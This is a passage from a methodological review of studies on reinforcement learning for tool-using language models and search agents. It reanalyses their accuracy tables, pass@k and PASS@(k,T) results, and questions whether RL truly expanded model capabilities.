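Lin and Xu read the trained model's outputs and identified three patterns that they call emergent. In the first, the model uses reasoning to turn the problem into one that a program can solve. For example, one problem asks how many pairs of numbers up to 100 allow a certain polygon to fit in a circle. The model derives an equation with inverse sines, then writes a program that tests all 10,000 pairs. Checking them in prose at only 20 tokens per pair would take 200,000 tokens, about 12 times the limit.

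The second pattern is exploration. In a problem about complex roots, the model guesses a bound from a simple case, computes roots for several other cases and then turns to an algebraic argument. The third is handing over a long calculation, such as the coordinates and vectors in a triangle problem.

The appendix gives one transcript for each pattern. The paper does not report how often the patterns occur, or any search for them in the untrained model with an interpreter. Lin and Xu describe the first two patterns as new strategies because a text-only model could not carry them out within the token limit. That makes them new relative to a model without a tool, but it does not show whether RL introduced them.

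The same paper shows that tool use can change substantially without a detectable change in accuracy. In one variant, Lin and Xu increased the advantage of correct responses that called the interpreter early. On the 2025 AIME, the first call moved from about 4,000 tokens into the response to about 1,000, and the number of programs per response rose from 1.3 to 3.3. Accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of the ordinary run, so a matched comparison of accuracy would not have shown the change in tool use.

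### Testing a tool-trained model without its tool

Ma and colleagues offer the fullest set of controls, in their experiments with the crop-and-zoom tool. They trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B and Qwen3-VL-8B on about 15,000 questions with GRPO, rewarding only correct answers. They tested 21 checkpoints of each run, including the start, on six benchmarks with and without the tool. Then they trained both models again with no tool access and otherwise the same procedure. The average scores, in percent, were:

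| Checkpoint and test | Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen3-VL |
|---|---|---|
| Start, without tool | 48.4 | 53.0 |
| Start, with tool | 41.9 | 61.2 |
| RL without tool, tested without it | 64.4 | 67.8 |
| RL with tool, tested without it | 63.4 | 69.3 |
| RL with tool, tested with it | 65.4 | 74.2 |

(Another table in the paper gives 63.6 and 68.1 for the fourth row.)

These figures can be divided in the same way as those in the invented example. For Qwen2.5-VL, which had no earlier training on this tool, the full gain of 17.0 points consists of −6.5 for access, 16.0 for RL in general and 7.5 for the interaction. Most of the interaction offset the initial loss from access, so after RL the tool user scored only 1 point higher than the model trained without the tool.

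Qwen3-VL's developers had already trained it on the tool. Its gain of 21.2 points consists of 8.2 from access to the tool, 14.8 from RL in general and −1.8 from the interaction between the two. The intervals on the individual scores are about ±2.5 points, so −1.8 is compatible with zero. The gain from the first row to the last is larger for Qwen3-VL, but its accuracy gives no evidence that RL taught it to get more from the tool.

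Ma and colleagues divide the gain differently, using the tool-trained model alone. They call the change in its score without the tool the tool-free drift. The tool-induced drift is the change in the gap between its scores with and without the tool. The two add up to the change in the score with the tool:

- Qwen2.5-VL: 23.5 = 15.0 + 8.5
- Qwen3-VL: 13.0 = 16.3 − 3.3

The tool contribution ratio is the tool-induced share of total drift, with the absolute size of each drift summed over training. It was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL. Because the ratio uses absolute sizes, it isn't the share of the improvement that came from the tool. For Qwen3-VL, the tool-induced drift was negative, so the 0.22 measures how much the tool's advantage shrank.

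The largest change was in how often calling the tool led to a wrong answer on questions the model could answer without it. For Qwen2.5-VL, this harm rate fell from 40% before RL to 4% after. On questions it failed without the tool, its success rate after a call rose only from 10% to 13%. For Qwen3-VL, the harm rate fell from 16% to 7%, and the success rate fell from 41% to 37%. The success rates after RL are held down because the questions a model still fails without the tool are harder than those it failed at the start. On the original failures, Ma and colleagues found that success after a call rose substantially. They conclude that RL taught the models to "safely coexist" with the tool more than to master it. *Beacon* (2026), an evaluation of several visual reasoning models, similarly reports that errors from ineffective tool use largely cancel the gains.

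After reinforcement learning without tool access, Qwen2.5-VL almost stopped calling the tool when given it at test time, whereas the version trained with the tool kept calling it and correcting some answers with it. For Qwen3-VL, the rates of helpful and harmful calls developed similarly whether or not the model was trained with the tool. Training with the tool therefore helped maintain tool use that was weak to begin with, but made much less difference when tool use was already established.

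RL doesn't always make tool calls more common, even when the model can use the tool throughout. In *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), about 27% of rollouts used a tool at the first step, and the share stayed between 20% and 35% during training. In *Learning to Use Tools*, by contrast, the model had already been through SFT on tool use, and its executable calls rose from below one per rollout to about one while accuracy on Countdown improved.

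Training for reasoning and tool use together may also create a conflict between the two. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and Tool-use Compete in Agentic RL*, report that training for each often pushes the shared weights in different directions, and propose separate trainable weights for each. Such a conflict could produce a negative interaction, but Li, Yi and colleagues did not study the models that Ma and colleagues trained.

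### Why tool-free testing can't replace a text-only run

In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, the tool-trained model tested without its tool scored nearly the same as a model trained without the tool. Over the 21 checkpoints, the two scores differed by an average of 1.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 1.9 for Qwen3-VL. Ma and colleagues use this agreement to justify testing the tool-trained model without its tool as a practical reference, since this takes less compute than training a second model. The agreement comes from these runs only and may not hold for other tools.

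A tool-trained model can become dependent on its tool. Bai and colleagues found that their model's performance dropped sharply when they took away the interpreter, and suggest that RL had made code execution part of how it worked. In the invented example, suppose that the tool-trained model scores only 35 without the tool, although text-only RL reaches 45. Using the 35 as the estimate of what RL does in general would give

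(60 − 38) − (35 − 30) = 17

points for the interaction instead of 7. The error can also go the other way. If practice with the interpreter improved the model's prose reasoning more than text-only RL would, so that it scored 50 without the tool, the estimate would fall to 2.

A model that depends on the interpreter may have lost its ability to solve problems in prose, or may never have developed it because it used the interpreter instead during training. A text-only run trains on the same problems without the interpreter, so RL rewards different rollouts and produces a different model. Testing one checkpoint with and without the interpreter can't show what text-only training would have produced.

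The measured effect of tool access depends on how the tool is withheld. In one condition, Ma and colleagues left the tool's description in the prompt but blocked its use. Compared with removing the description as well, this lowered the untrained models' scores by 5.8 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 13.0 for Qwen3-VL. Using the blocked condition as the baseline would have raised the apparent effect of access for Qwen3-VL from 8.2 points to 21.2.

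However, removing the description changes the prompt as well as the tool, and that can help a model. *AlphaDiana* (2026), a system for measuring agents, tested a Kimi model on the 2026 AIME. The model was correct in 116 of 120 attempts without tools or their descriptions, compared with 104 with them. But it solved 29 of the 30 problems at least once without the tools and all 30 with them, so the better condition depends on whether one counts correct attempts or solved problems.

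### Several methods on the same model and problems

Li, Xu and colleagues trained text-only and tool-using baselines from the same two models on the same 2,795 problems. When told to use Python, models that write a long chain of reasoning before the answer called it only in the answer, if at all. The team's own method, DART, addresses this by adding hints to the reasoning. It starts with two ordinary rollouts, then picks a point where the model is uncertain about its next token, inserts a hint such as "maybe using python here is a good idea", and lets the model continue twice with an interpreter. It does this three times, which gives eight rollouts per problem.

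The shared beginnings allow DART to compare alternative continuations. It scores each section of a rollout by the share of its continuations that end in a correct answer, r(s), and gives the section an advantage of

A(s) = [r(s) − r(root)] + [r(s) − r(parent)]

where the root is the problem and the parent is the section just before. A program therefore earns extra credit if the rollouts that continue from it succeed more often than the alternatives. The hints are absent at test time.

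The table shows average accuracy in percent on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 and Qwen3-8B:

| Run | 4B, 2024 | 4B, 2025 | 8B, 2024 | 8B, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, text only | 52.2 | 46.4 | 64.2 | 52.1 |
| Text-only RL (DAPO) | 69.2 | 61.5 | 66.1 | 56.1 |
| ToRL method, with no calls during reasoning | 71.3 | 61.3 | 65.7 | 59.4 |
| Lin and Xu's early-call method | 70.6 | 63.9 | 69.1 | 61.1 |
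| DART | 73.5 | 65.6 | 68.9 | 57.6 |

For the 4B model, text-only RL accounts for about four fifths of DART's gain over the untrained checkpoint. The rest is about 4 points on each test. For the 8B model, DART leads text-only RL by 2.8 and 1.5 points. As in the pass@k comparison by Lin and Xu, these differences combine the effect of interpreter access with any interaction between access and RL training, because the table has no untrained model with an interpreter.

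Part of the gain from text-only RL may have come from learning to finish responses within the 16,384-token limit. Li, Xu and colleagues describe the 4B model as the stronger of the two, yet it scores lower than the other before training. The limit may have cut off many of its responses. If so, RL could have raised its score by making its responses shorter, with or without a tool.

The runs use the same model and problems but different algorithms. The text-only run discarded groups with uniform results and penalized overlong responses, whereas DART used its tree of rollouts to assign credit. When Li, Xu and colleagues replaced this scheme with one like GRPO's, the 4B model scored 70.6 on the 2024 AIME, 1.4 points above text-only RL, and 61.7 on the 2025 AIME, practically level with it. Most of DART's lead for that model therefore depends on how it assigns credit, and a text-only method could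 assign credit the same way. A closer control would do so while branching at the same points without the Python hint.

The model in the ToRL run was prompted to write programs but made no tool calls within its reasoning, so the run became a second text-only control. On the 2025 AIME, the 8B model scored 3.3 points higher in this run than in the text-only DAPO run, and 1.8 points higher than with DART. Two runs without tool use can therefore differ by more than the tool's apparent effect, which here is DART's 1.5-point lead over DAPO.

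The data also include a supervised fine-tuning control, trained on about 11,000 of the models' own correct rollouts with hints and code. On the 2024 AIME, it scored 44.3% for the 4B model and 35.8% for the 8B model, below the untrained checkpoints. Li, Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to supervised fine-tuning disturbing what a model has already learned. Poor fine-tuning settings, which Limozin and colleagues found in other weak baselines, could also explain it, and no comparison of settings rules this out.

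The untrained 4B model could already use the hints at the first training step. On 36% of problems, at least one rollout with a hint succeeded while both ordinary rollouts failed. This doesn't show that the tool helped, because each problem had six rollouts with hints and only two without. If every rollout had an independent 20% chance of success, the same pattern would occur on 0.8² × (1 − 0.8⁶) = 47% of problems. Extra attempts alone could not produce a figure much higher than that, so the later rise to about 60% suggests that rollouts with hints had become more successful than those without.

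Behavior changed more than accuracy. After DART, the models called Python about 11 to 13 times per response on the 2024 AIME without any hint, while the ToRL run on the same problems left this number at zero. This is good evidence that DART made tool calls within the reasoning common, but not that it created them, since the untrained model had already written working programs when given hints.

More calls don't necessarily mean more useful ones. When Li, Xu and colleagues reproduced the early-call method, the 8B model averaged about 10 calls per response on the 2025 AIME. The researchers often found empty calls, such as a program with a single print statement. Lin and Xu had looked for trivial early calls in their own version and found none.

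## Sampling tool-using agents many times

Bai and colleagues gave an untrained model a code interpreter, sampled it many times, and found that it solved more problems than their RL model. Zhai and colleagues ran a similar test with a search tool and got the opposite result. Their RL agent solved 81 of 100 two-step questions within 64 attempts, and the untrained agent solved 77. They conclude that RL expanded what the agent can do, unlike in Yue and colleagues' experiments on reasoning without tools. Lin and Xu had also reported an RL model that stayed ahead over many attempts, but only their RL model had a tool, whereas Zhai and colleagues gave one to both models.

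### Attempts and searches are separate budgets

PASS@(k,T) limits both the number of attempts, k, and the number of searches in each attempt, T, because some questions need the result of one search to write the next query. For example, to find the nationality of a film's director, the agent first has to find out who the director is. Other questions need two searches that don't depend on each other. To find out which of two magazines is older, the agent can search for each one using the names in the question.

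For each T, researchers sample rollouts under that limit and apply the usual pass@k estimator. Setting T = 0 gives the ordinary pass@k of a model that answers from memory.

Extra attempts made up for the lack of a second search more often than the film example suggests. With one search per attempt, the untrained agent solved 67 of the 100 dependent questions within 64 attempts. With two searches but only one attempt, it solved 34.1%. Each question came with a collection of ten paragraphs, two of which held the evidence. The agent could probably guess some of the missing names, or find the second paragraph directly with words from the question. Allowing a second search raised the number solved within 64 attempts from 67 to 76, and allowing up to five raised it to 77.

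### One search agent, trained in two ways

Zhai and colleagues started from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and gave it a single tool, which returned the paragraph that best matched the words of a query. The prompted control was this model with instructions for using the tool. Both trained versions used the same 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions require evidence from two Wikipedia paragraphs. Half were "bridge" questions, in which the second search depends on the first, and half were "comparison" questions, in which the two searches are independent.

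The RL version trained with GRPO for 1,000 steps. Each step used two questions with eight rollouts per question, and a rollout earned a reward only if its answer matched the reference answer. The SFT version trained on one demonstration per question. The team built the demonstrations from HotPotQA's annotations, using a template in which the agent searches for the exact title of the first evidence paragraph, then the exact title of the second, and then answers.

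The test used 100 new questions of each type, plus 100 mathematics problems without the tool as a check on side effects. The team drew 64 rollouts per problem at a temperature of 0.7, and for the search questions repeated this for limits of 0, 1, 2, 3 and 5 searches. These are the bridge results with up to five searches:

| Attempts | Prompted | SFT | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36.3% | 27.4% | 33.5% |
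| 4 | 53.5% | 48.9% | 54.1% |
| 16 | 67.5% | 64.1% | 69.0% |
| 64 | 77% | 73% | 81% |

With one attempt, the RL agent did slightly worse than the untrained one. It caught up at about four attempts, then pulled further ahead. Zhai and colleagues interpret this widening gap as a sign that RL expanded what the agent could do, since an agent that had only become more reliable would have its largest lead at one attempt. In Yue and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, the RL model was ahead at first and fell behind with more attempts.

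The next table counts the problems that each version gained and lost relative to another, with 64 attempts:

| Versions compared | Bridge | Comparison | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL against prompted | 5 gained, 1 lost | 5 gained, 1 lost | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| SFT against prompted | 3 gained, 7 lost | 5 gained, 2 lost | 5 gained, 0 lost |
| RL against SFT | 9 gained, 1 lost | – | – |

### How much six questions can show

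The claim that RL expanded the agent's abilities on bridge questions depends on the six questions that only one of the two agents solved. If RL had made no difference, each of these questions would be equally likely to have been solved by either agent, and a split at least as uneven as 5 to 1 would occur about 22% of the time (p = 0.22). This result is therefore weak evidence on its own. Adding the comparison questions makes the split 10 to 2 (p = 0.04), which is stronger evidence.

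Comparison questions are a poor test of ability when an agent gets 64 attempts. Many offer only two possible answers, so an agent guessing at random would almost certainly be right at least once. The SFT agent solved 67 of the 100 comparison questions without any search, and the RL agent solved 24. The untrained agent solved only 6, probably because it rarely gave a final answer before searching.

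The mathematics results give a rough idea of how much change to expect from chance. Neither version was trained on mathematics, yet the SFT version gained five problems and lost none, a larger net change than the one used to support the claim about RL. The RL version gained three and lost three.

An agent that fails a question in all 64 rollouts may still have a success rate of up to 4.6% on it. The untrained agent failed all 64 rollouts on 23 bridge questions. If its true success rate on each were 1%, a second batch of 64 rollouts per question would solve about 11 of them, and an observer who didn't know that both batches came from the same agent would count these as new abilities.

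Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulating new batches of 64 attempts, using each agent's observed success rate on each question. In these simulations, RL gained an average of 5.0 bridge questions and lost 2.7, so its lead fell from 4 questions to 2.3. The 95% intervals for the gains (2 to 8) and losses (1 to 5) overlap. The simulation gives an agent no chance of solving a question it never solved in the original attempts, so it can drop a solved question but never add an unsolved one. This is why its interval for the RL agent's total, 74 to 80, does not include the reported 81.

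More rollouts on the six questions would be a better check. Drawing 1,024 per question from each agent, about 12,000 in total, would take 7 to 20 minutes on one GPU at the speeds the paper reports. The team could also have reused its runs with limits of one, two and three searches, which provide another 192 attempts per question, because a correct answer within those limits also counts when the limit is five.

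The comparison with SFT is statistically stronger, with a split of 9 to 1 (p = 0.02), although this is the most favorable of several comparisons. The paper also says that SFT reduced the agent's abilities on bridge questions, but the split there was 3 gained to 7 lost (p = 0.34).

Even if RL did better than SFT, the cause is uncertain. Zhai and colleagues attribute the difference to exploration because both versions used the same questions. But the RL agent learned from 16,000 of its own rollouts over 55 hours, while the SFT agent learned from 200 templated demonstrations in 12 minutes. None of those demonstrations showed a failed search or a query that needed rewording. Comparing the RL agent with one fine-tuned on the untrained agent's own correct rollouts would be a fairer test of whether exploration during RL mattered.

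All of these tests treat the trained agents as fixed, so they don't account for differences between training runs. There was only one complete RL run. It solved 78 bridge questions at step 850, one more than the untrained agent, and 81 at step 1,000, although the average training reward had not risen between those steps. A second run, with a bonus for retrieving new combinations of paragraphs, stopped early at step 700 and also solved 78. Chance could explain the rise from 78 to 81, which Zhai and colleagues interpret as continuing progress.

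### The lead with fewer searches

The runs with other search limits provide further evidence, because each used new rollouts. This table shows the RL agent's lead over the untrained agent on bridge questions, in percentage points:

| Maximum searches | 1 attempt | 4 attempts | 16 attempts | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
| 1 | −3.5 | 0.0 | 1.7 | 4.0 |
| 2 | −1.4 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 |
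| 3 | −2.9 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 5 | −2.8 | 0.6 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

The RL agent leads at 64 attempts in every row, so its advantage on these 100 questions is probably not due to one lucky batch of rollouts. Its lead does not always widen with more attempts, however. With three searches, the lead shrank from 3.5 points at 16 attempts to 2.0 at 64, even though the bottom two rows should look alike because neither agent gained much from a third search.

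The table also casts doubt on Zhai and colleagues' explanation for the lead, which is that the expansion is specific to tasks that need a sequence of dependent searches. The RL agent led by the same 4 points when it could search only once, and by 6 points when it couldn't search at all. Better use of one result to write the next query can't explain either lead. The RL agent may have led because it gave a definite answer more often, or because it was better at wording the answer the way the scorer required.

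On comparison questions, allowing more searches sometimes made the agents less accurate. The untrained agent scored 31.6% in a single attempt with up to two searches, but 18.6% with up to five. The paper includes a proof that PASS@(k,T) can never fall as the search limit T rises, because a rollout that succeeds with two searches is still valid when five are allowed. The proof assumes that the same rollouts count under both limits, but the team sampled rollouts separately for each limit.

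The scores can fall because they come from separate samples, but chance can't explain a 13-point drop when each score averages 6,400 rollouts. The limit must have changed what the agent did. A looser limit may have let it keep searching when it should have answered.

With up to five searches, RL raised single-attempt accuracy on comparison questions from 18.6% to 27.8%. With up to two searches, the untrained agent scored 31.6%, higher than the RL agent did under any limit. A prompted control with a well-chosen search limit would therefore have removed the whole gain.

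### More varied attempts

On bridge questions with at least one search, the RL agent was less accurate in a single attempt but solved more questions in 64 attempts. Raising the sampling temperature often has the same effect because it makes the attempts more varied. The RL agent's searches were also more varied, with an average of 45.5 different query sequences in 64 rollouts on a bridge question, compared with 40.1 for the untrained agent and 14.7 for the SFT agent.

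If the untrained agent also solved about 81 questions at a somewhat higher temperature, RL would have added little beyond what raising the temperature can do. Zhai and colleagues used only one temperature, and they list a temperature sweep among the most important next experiments, along with larger models and limits above five searches. They raise the opposite concern, that RL might have made the agent's output less varied and so lowered its score at 64 attempts.

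They also counted how many of each trained agent's query sequences never appeared in the untrained agent's rollouts for the same question. The share was 83.9% for the RL agent and 97.7% for the SFT agent, which they take as a sign that RL stayed closer to the original behavior. But they don't report the share for a second batch from the untrained agent, which could be just as high. For example, if 25 of its 64 rollouts use one common sequence and the other 39 are all different, there are 40 different sequences, about the observed average. If a second batch had the same pattern and shared only the common sequence with the first, 39 of its 40 sequences, or 97.5%, would count as new.

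Different queries may also retrieve the same paragraph, since there were only ten to choose from. Counting the distinct paragraphs retrieved would show more directly whether the agents had found different information.

### What improved, searching or reading

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL mainly improved how the agent used the retrieved paragraphs, not what it searched for. Part of their evidence is that the untrained model predicted the RL agent's queries better than the agent's reasoning, with perplexities of 2.07 and 3.08 in 200 successful rollouts.

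This difference may have existed before RL. Queries often repeat names from the question, which makes them easier to predict than reasoning in prose, where the agent has more choice of words. The paper gives no perplexities for the untrained agent's own rollouts, so there is no baseline to subtract. The SFT agent's values were higher on both parts, at 2.73 and 3.93, which supports the narrower claim that SFT moved the agent further from its starting behavior than RL did.

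In another analysis, the team took the queries and paragraphs from one agent's successful rollouts, removed the reasoning, and asked either agent for a short answer:

| Searches from | Answer by | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained agent | Untrained agent | 10 of 77 |
| Untrained agent | RL agent | 11 of 77 |
| RL agent | Untrained agent | 12 of 81 |
| RL agent | RL agent | 12 of 81 |

These differences are far too small to show where the improvement comes from. If anything, they favor the RL agent's searches, contrary to the paper's main conclusion. All the paragraphs came from rollouts that had ended in a correct answer, yet accuracy was below 15%. The prompt for this test didn't allow any reasoning before the answer, so it probably removed much of what the team wanted to measure.

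The team also read the rollouts for the five bridge questions that only the RL agent solved. In all five, the untrained agent found the first paragraph but then reworded the first question, wrote an overly specific query, or picked the wrong name. The RL agent usually copied the right name directly into its next search. This is the paper's most concrete evidence about what changed, though it covers only five questions, chosen because the RL agent had succeeded on them. It also shows that searching and reading are hard to separate, because an agent that misreads a paragraph writes a bad second query.

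A different search agent provides a clearer version of the swap. *KARL* (2026) describes RL on GLM 4.5 Air, a much larger model, for research questions that can take up to 200 steps. When its history becomes too long, the agent writes a summary and continues from that. The team let one version of the model search and another write the summaries, and measured the score on a benchmark called BrowseComp-Plus:

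| Searches by | Summaries by untrained model | Summaries by RL model |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 0.44 | 0.54 |
| RL model | 0.46 | 0.57 |

Replacing only the searcher added 0.02, while replacing only the summarizer added 0.10, so most of this agent's gain came from deciding what to keep from the retrieved text. This agrees with Zhai and colleagues' conclusion about their own agent and rests on better evidence, although writing summaries is a more specific skill than reading a paragraph.

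### Expansion "via reweighting"

Zhai and colleagues conclude that RL expands the agent's capability boundary "via reweighting". But their formal definition of the boundary allows unlimited attempts, and under that definition reweighting can't expand it, because it can't add a problem that the starting model could never solve.

Both halves can be true if "boundary" means the set of problems solved within 64 attempts, which is what the experiment measured. If RL raises the share of rollouts in which the agent copies the director's name into its second query from 1% to 10%, the question can look newly solvable even though the agent could already copy the name before RL.

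In this sense the paper's conclusion is reasonable, but the only sampling budget tested was 64, so it isn't reasonable to say that the untrained agent could not answer the new questions "at any sampling budget."

The data fit less well with the paper's further claim that RL shifted probability toward strategies that more often lead to a correct answer. That shift should raise accuracy in a single attempt, but on bridge questions accuracy fell by 2.8 points. The agent must have become less reliable on some questions it could already solve while it improved on harder ones.

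### The same metric on other tasks

Zhu and colleagues applied PASS@(k,T) to a wider range of tasks, with up to 128 attempts. They trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B on a game about crossing a frozen lake, the programming task with unit-test feedback, function calls, and database queries. The RL models stayed ahead of their starting checkpoints as the number of attempts grew. This also held for two other RL algorithms, for two models from other families, and on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks.

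These results are stronger than those for the search agent because the pattern recurred in many separate training runs. They still don't show that the starting checkpoints lacked the ability, since 128 failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 2.3%. Training also used a temperature of 1.0 with no top-p cutoff, while the tests used 0.6 with top-p at 0.9, so the tests may have excluded some of the starting checkpoints' behavior that RL could find and reward.

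The lead also depended on how many turns each attempt could take. The table shows the percentage of tasks solved within eight attempts, before and after GRPO:

| Task | 4B, quarter of the turns | 4B, all turns | 8B, quarter of the turns | 8B, all turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 | 34.0 → 31.9 | 58.5 → 78.0 |
| Programming | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 | 42.8 → 31.5 | 56.8 → 66.5 |
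| Function calls | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 | 4.8 → 3.8 | 37.8 → 45.0 |
| Database queries | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 | 29.8 → 27.0 | 40.8 → 49.4 |

RL helped in every case when the agents had all their turns, but in none when they had a quarter of them, even though a model could in principle solve every programming and database task in one turn. Researchers who tested only with a tight turn limit would have concluded that RL made these agents worse. These results are better evidence for a separate T axis than the bridge questions are.

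The loss under tight turn limits came partly from always training with the same generous limit. Zhu and colleagues also trained the 8B model with a limit that varied at random. With a quarter of the turns, that model solved 45.5% of the programming tasks, slightly more than before RL, and it kept its gain when allowed all the turns.

They also looked for the source of the gain. From the same point in a programming task, the RL model wrote a better next program than its starting checkpoint in only 46.8% of cases, but in 67.3% when the program had first been damaged. In the function-calling task, they collected 191 rollouts that had just produced a tool error and let each model take one more step. The starting checkpoint fixed the error in 27.2% of cases and the RL model in 41.4%.

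The papers claiming emergent self-correction leave out this last comparison, the number of repairs per error. It supports the claim that RL made repair more common, but it also shows that the model already repaired more than a quarter of its errors before RL.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that RL helps the model combine familiar actions into long sequences it would rarely have completed before. On Terminal-Bench, the starting checkpoint assigned the RL model's individual actions only slightly lower probability than its own. But a whole successful rollout was about 10^99 times more likely under the RL model than under the starting checkpoint (a log-probability difference of about 228).

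The factor is less impressive than it looks because it applies to one exact text. If RL raised the log-probability of each token by 0.1 just by changing the model's style, the log-probability of a 2,000-token rollout would rise by 200.

### Sixteen attempts or fewer

Other studies of agents have sampled fewer attempts. *KARL* reports the best score among k attempts on TREC-Biogen, a set of biomedical questions with graded answers. After three rounds of RL, the agent's average score in one attempt matched the starting model's best of eight, and its best of two exceeded the starting model's best of 16. The paper concludes that the trained agent solves problems in two attempts that the starting model can't solve in 16. But these are averages of graded scores, so the trained agent may instead have written more complete answers to questions the starting model could partly answer.

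The same paper followed individual BrowseComp-Plus questions through one round of RL. After training, the model succeeded at least once on 37.2% of the questions that the starting model had failed in all 16 attempts, even though the team had removed these questions from the training data. But if the starting model's true success rate on them were 3%, it would succeed at least once on 39% of them given another 16 attempts. Sampling the starting model again would show how much of the change came from RL.

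The starting model also often used up all 200 steps without reaching an answer. After the first round of RL, the median length of the rollouts kept for training fell from 50 steps to 20. The starting model may therefore have been able to answer some of the newly solved questions with a higher step limit.

The results for agents that fix software bugs are mixed. Two papers use *SWE-bench*, a collection of real issues from public code repositories, to compare RL-trained models with the SFT checkpoints where RL began. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) reports the share of issues solved at least once in eight attempts. *SWE-Master* (2026) reports the score when a selection method produces one answer from eight attempts, so its figures also depend on that method.

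| Study and test | One attempt: SFT | One attempt: RL | Eight attempts: SFT | Eight attempts: RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Teaching Agents*, 270 held-out issues | 35.2% | 43.0% | 51.1% | 60.7% |
| *Teaching Agents*, 731 issues from the harder SWE-bench Pro | 15.7% | 20.2% | 19.6% | 22.8% |
| *SWE-Master*, SWE-bench Verified | 57.8% | 61.4% | 70.2% | 70.8% |

With eight attempts, RL's lead grew from 7.8 points to 9.6 in the first row, shrank from 4.5 to 3.2 in the second, and almost disappeared in the third. The first two rows come from the same trained model, so even the direction of the change depends on the test problems. Eight attempts are too few to show what the SFT checkpoint could not do.

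*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* used RL to reward an agent both for correct fixes and for how it checked its work. With an outcome-based reward for correct fixes alone, the share of held-out issues the agent solved within eight attempts rose from 51.1% to 56.7%, but the agent got little better at checking its work. The paper's measure of verification precision rose only from 26.8 to 28.5, compared with 41.7 under the full reward.
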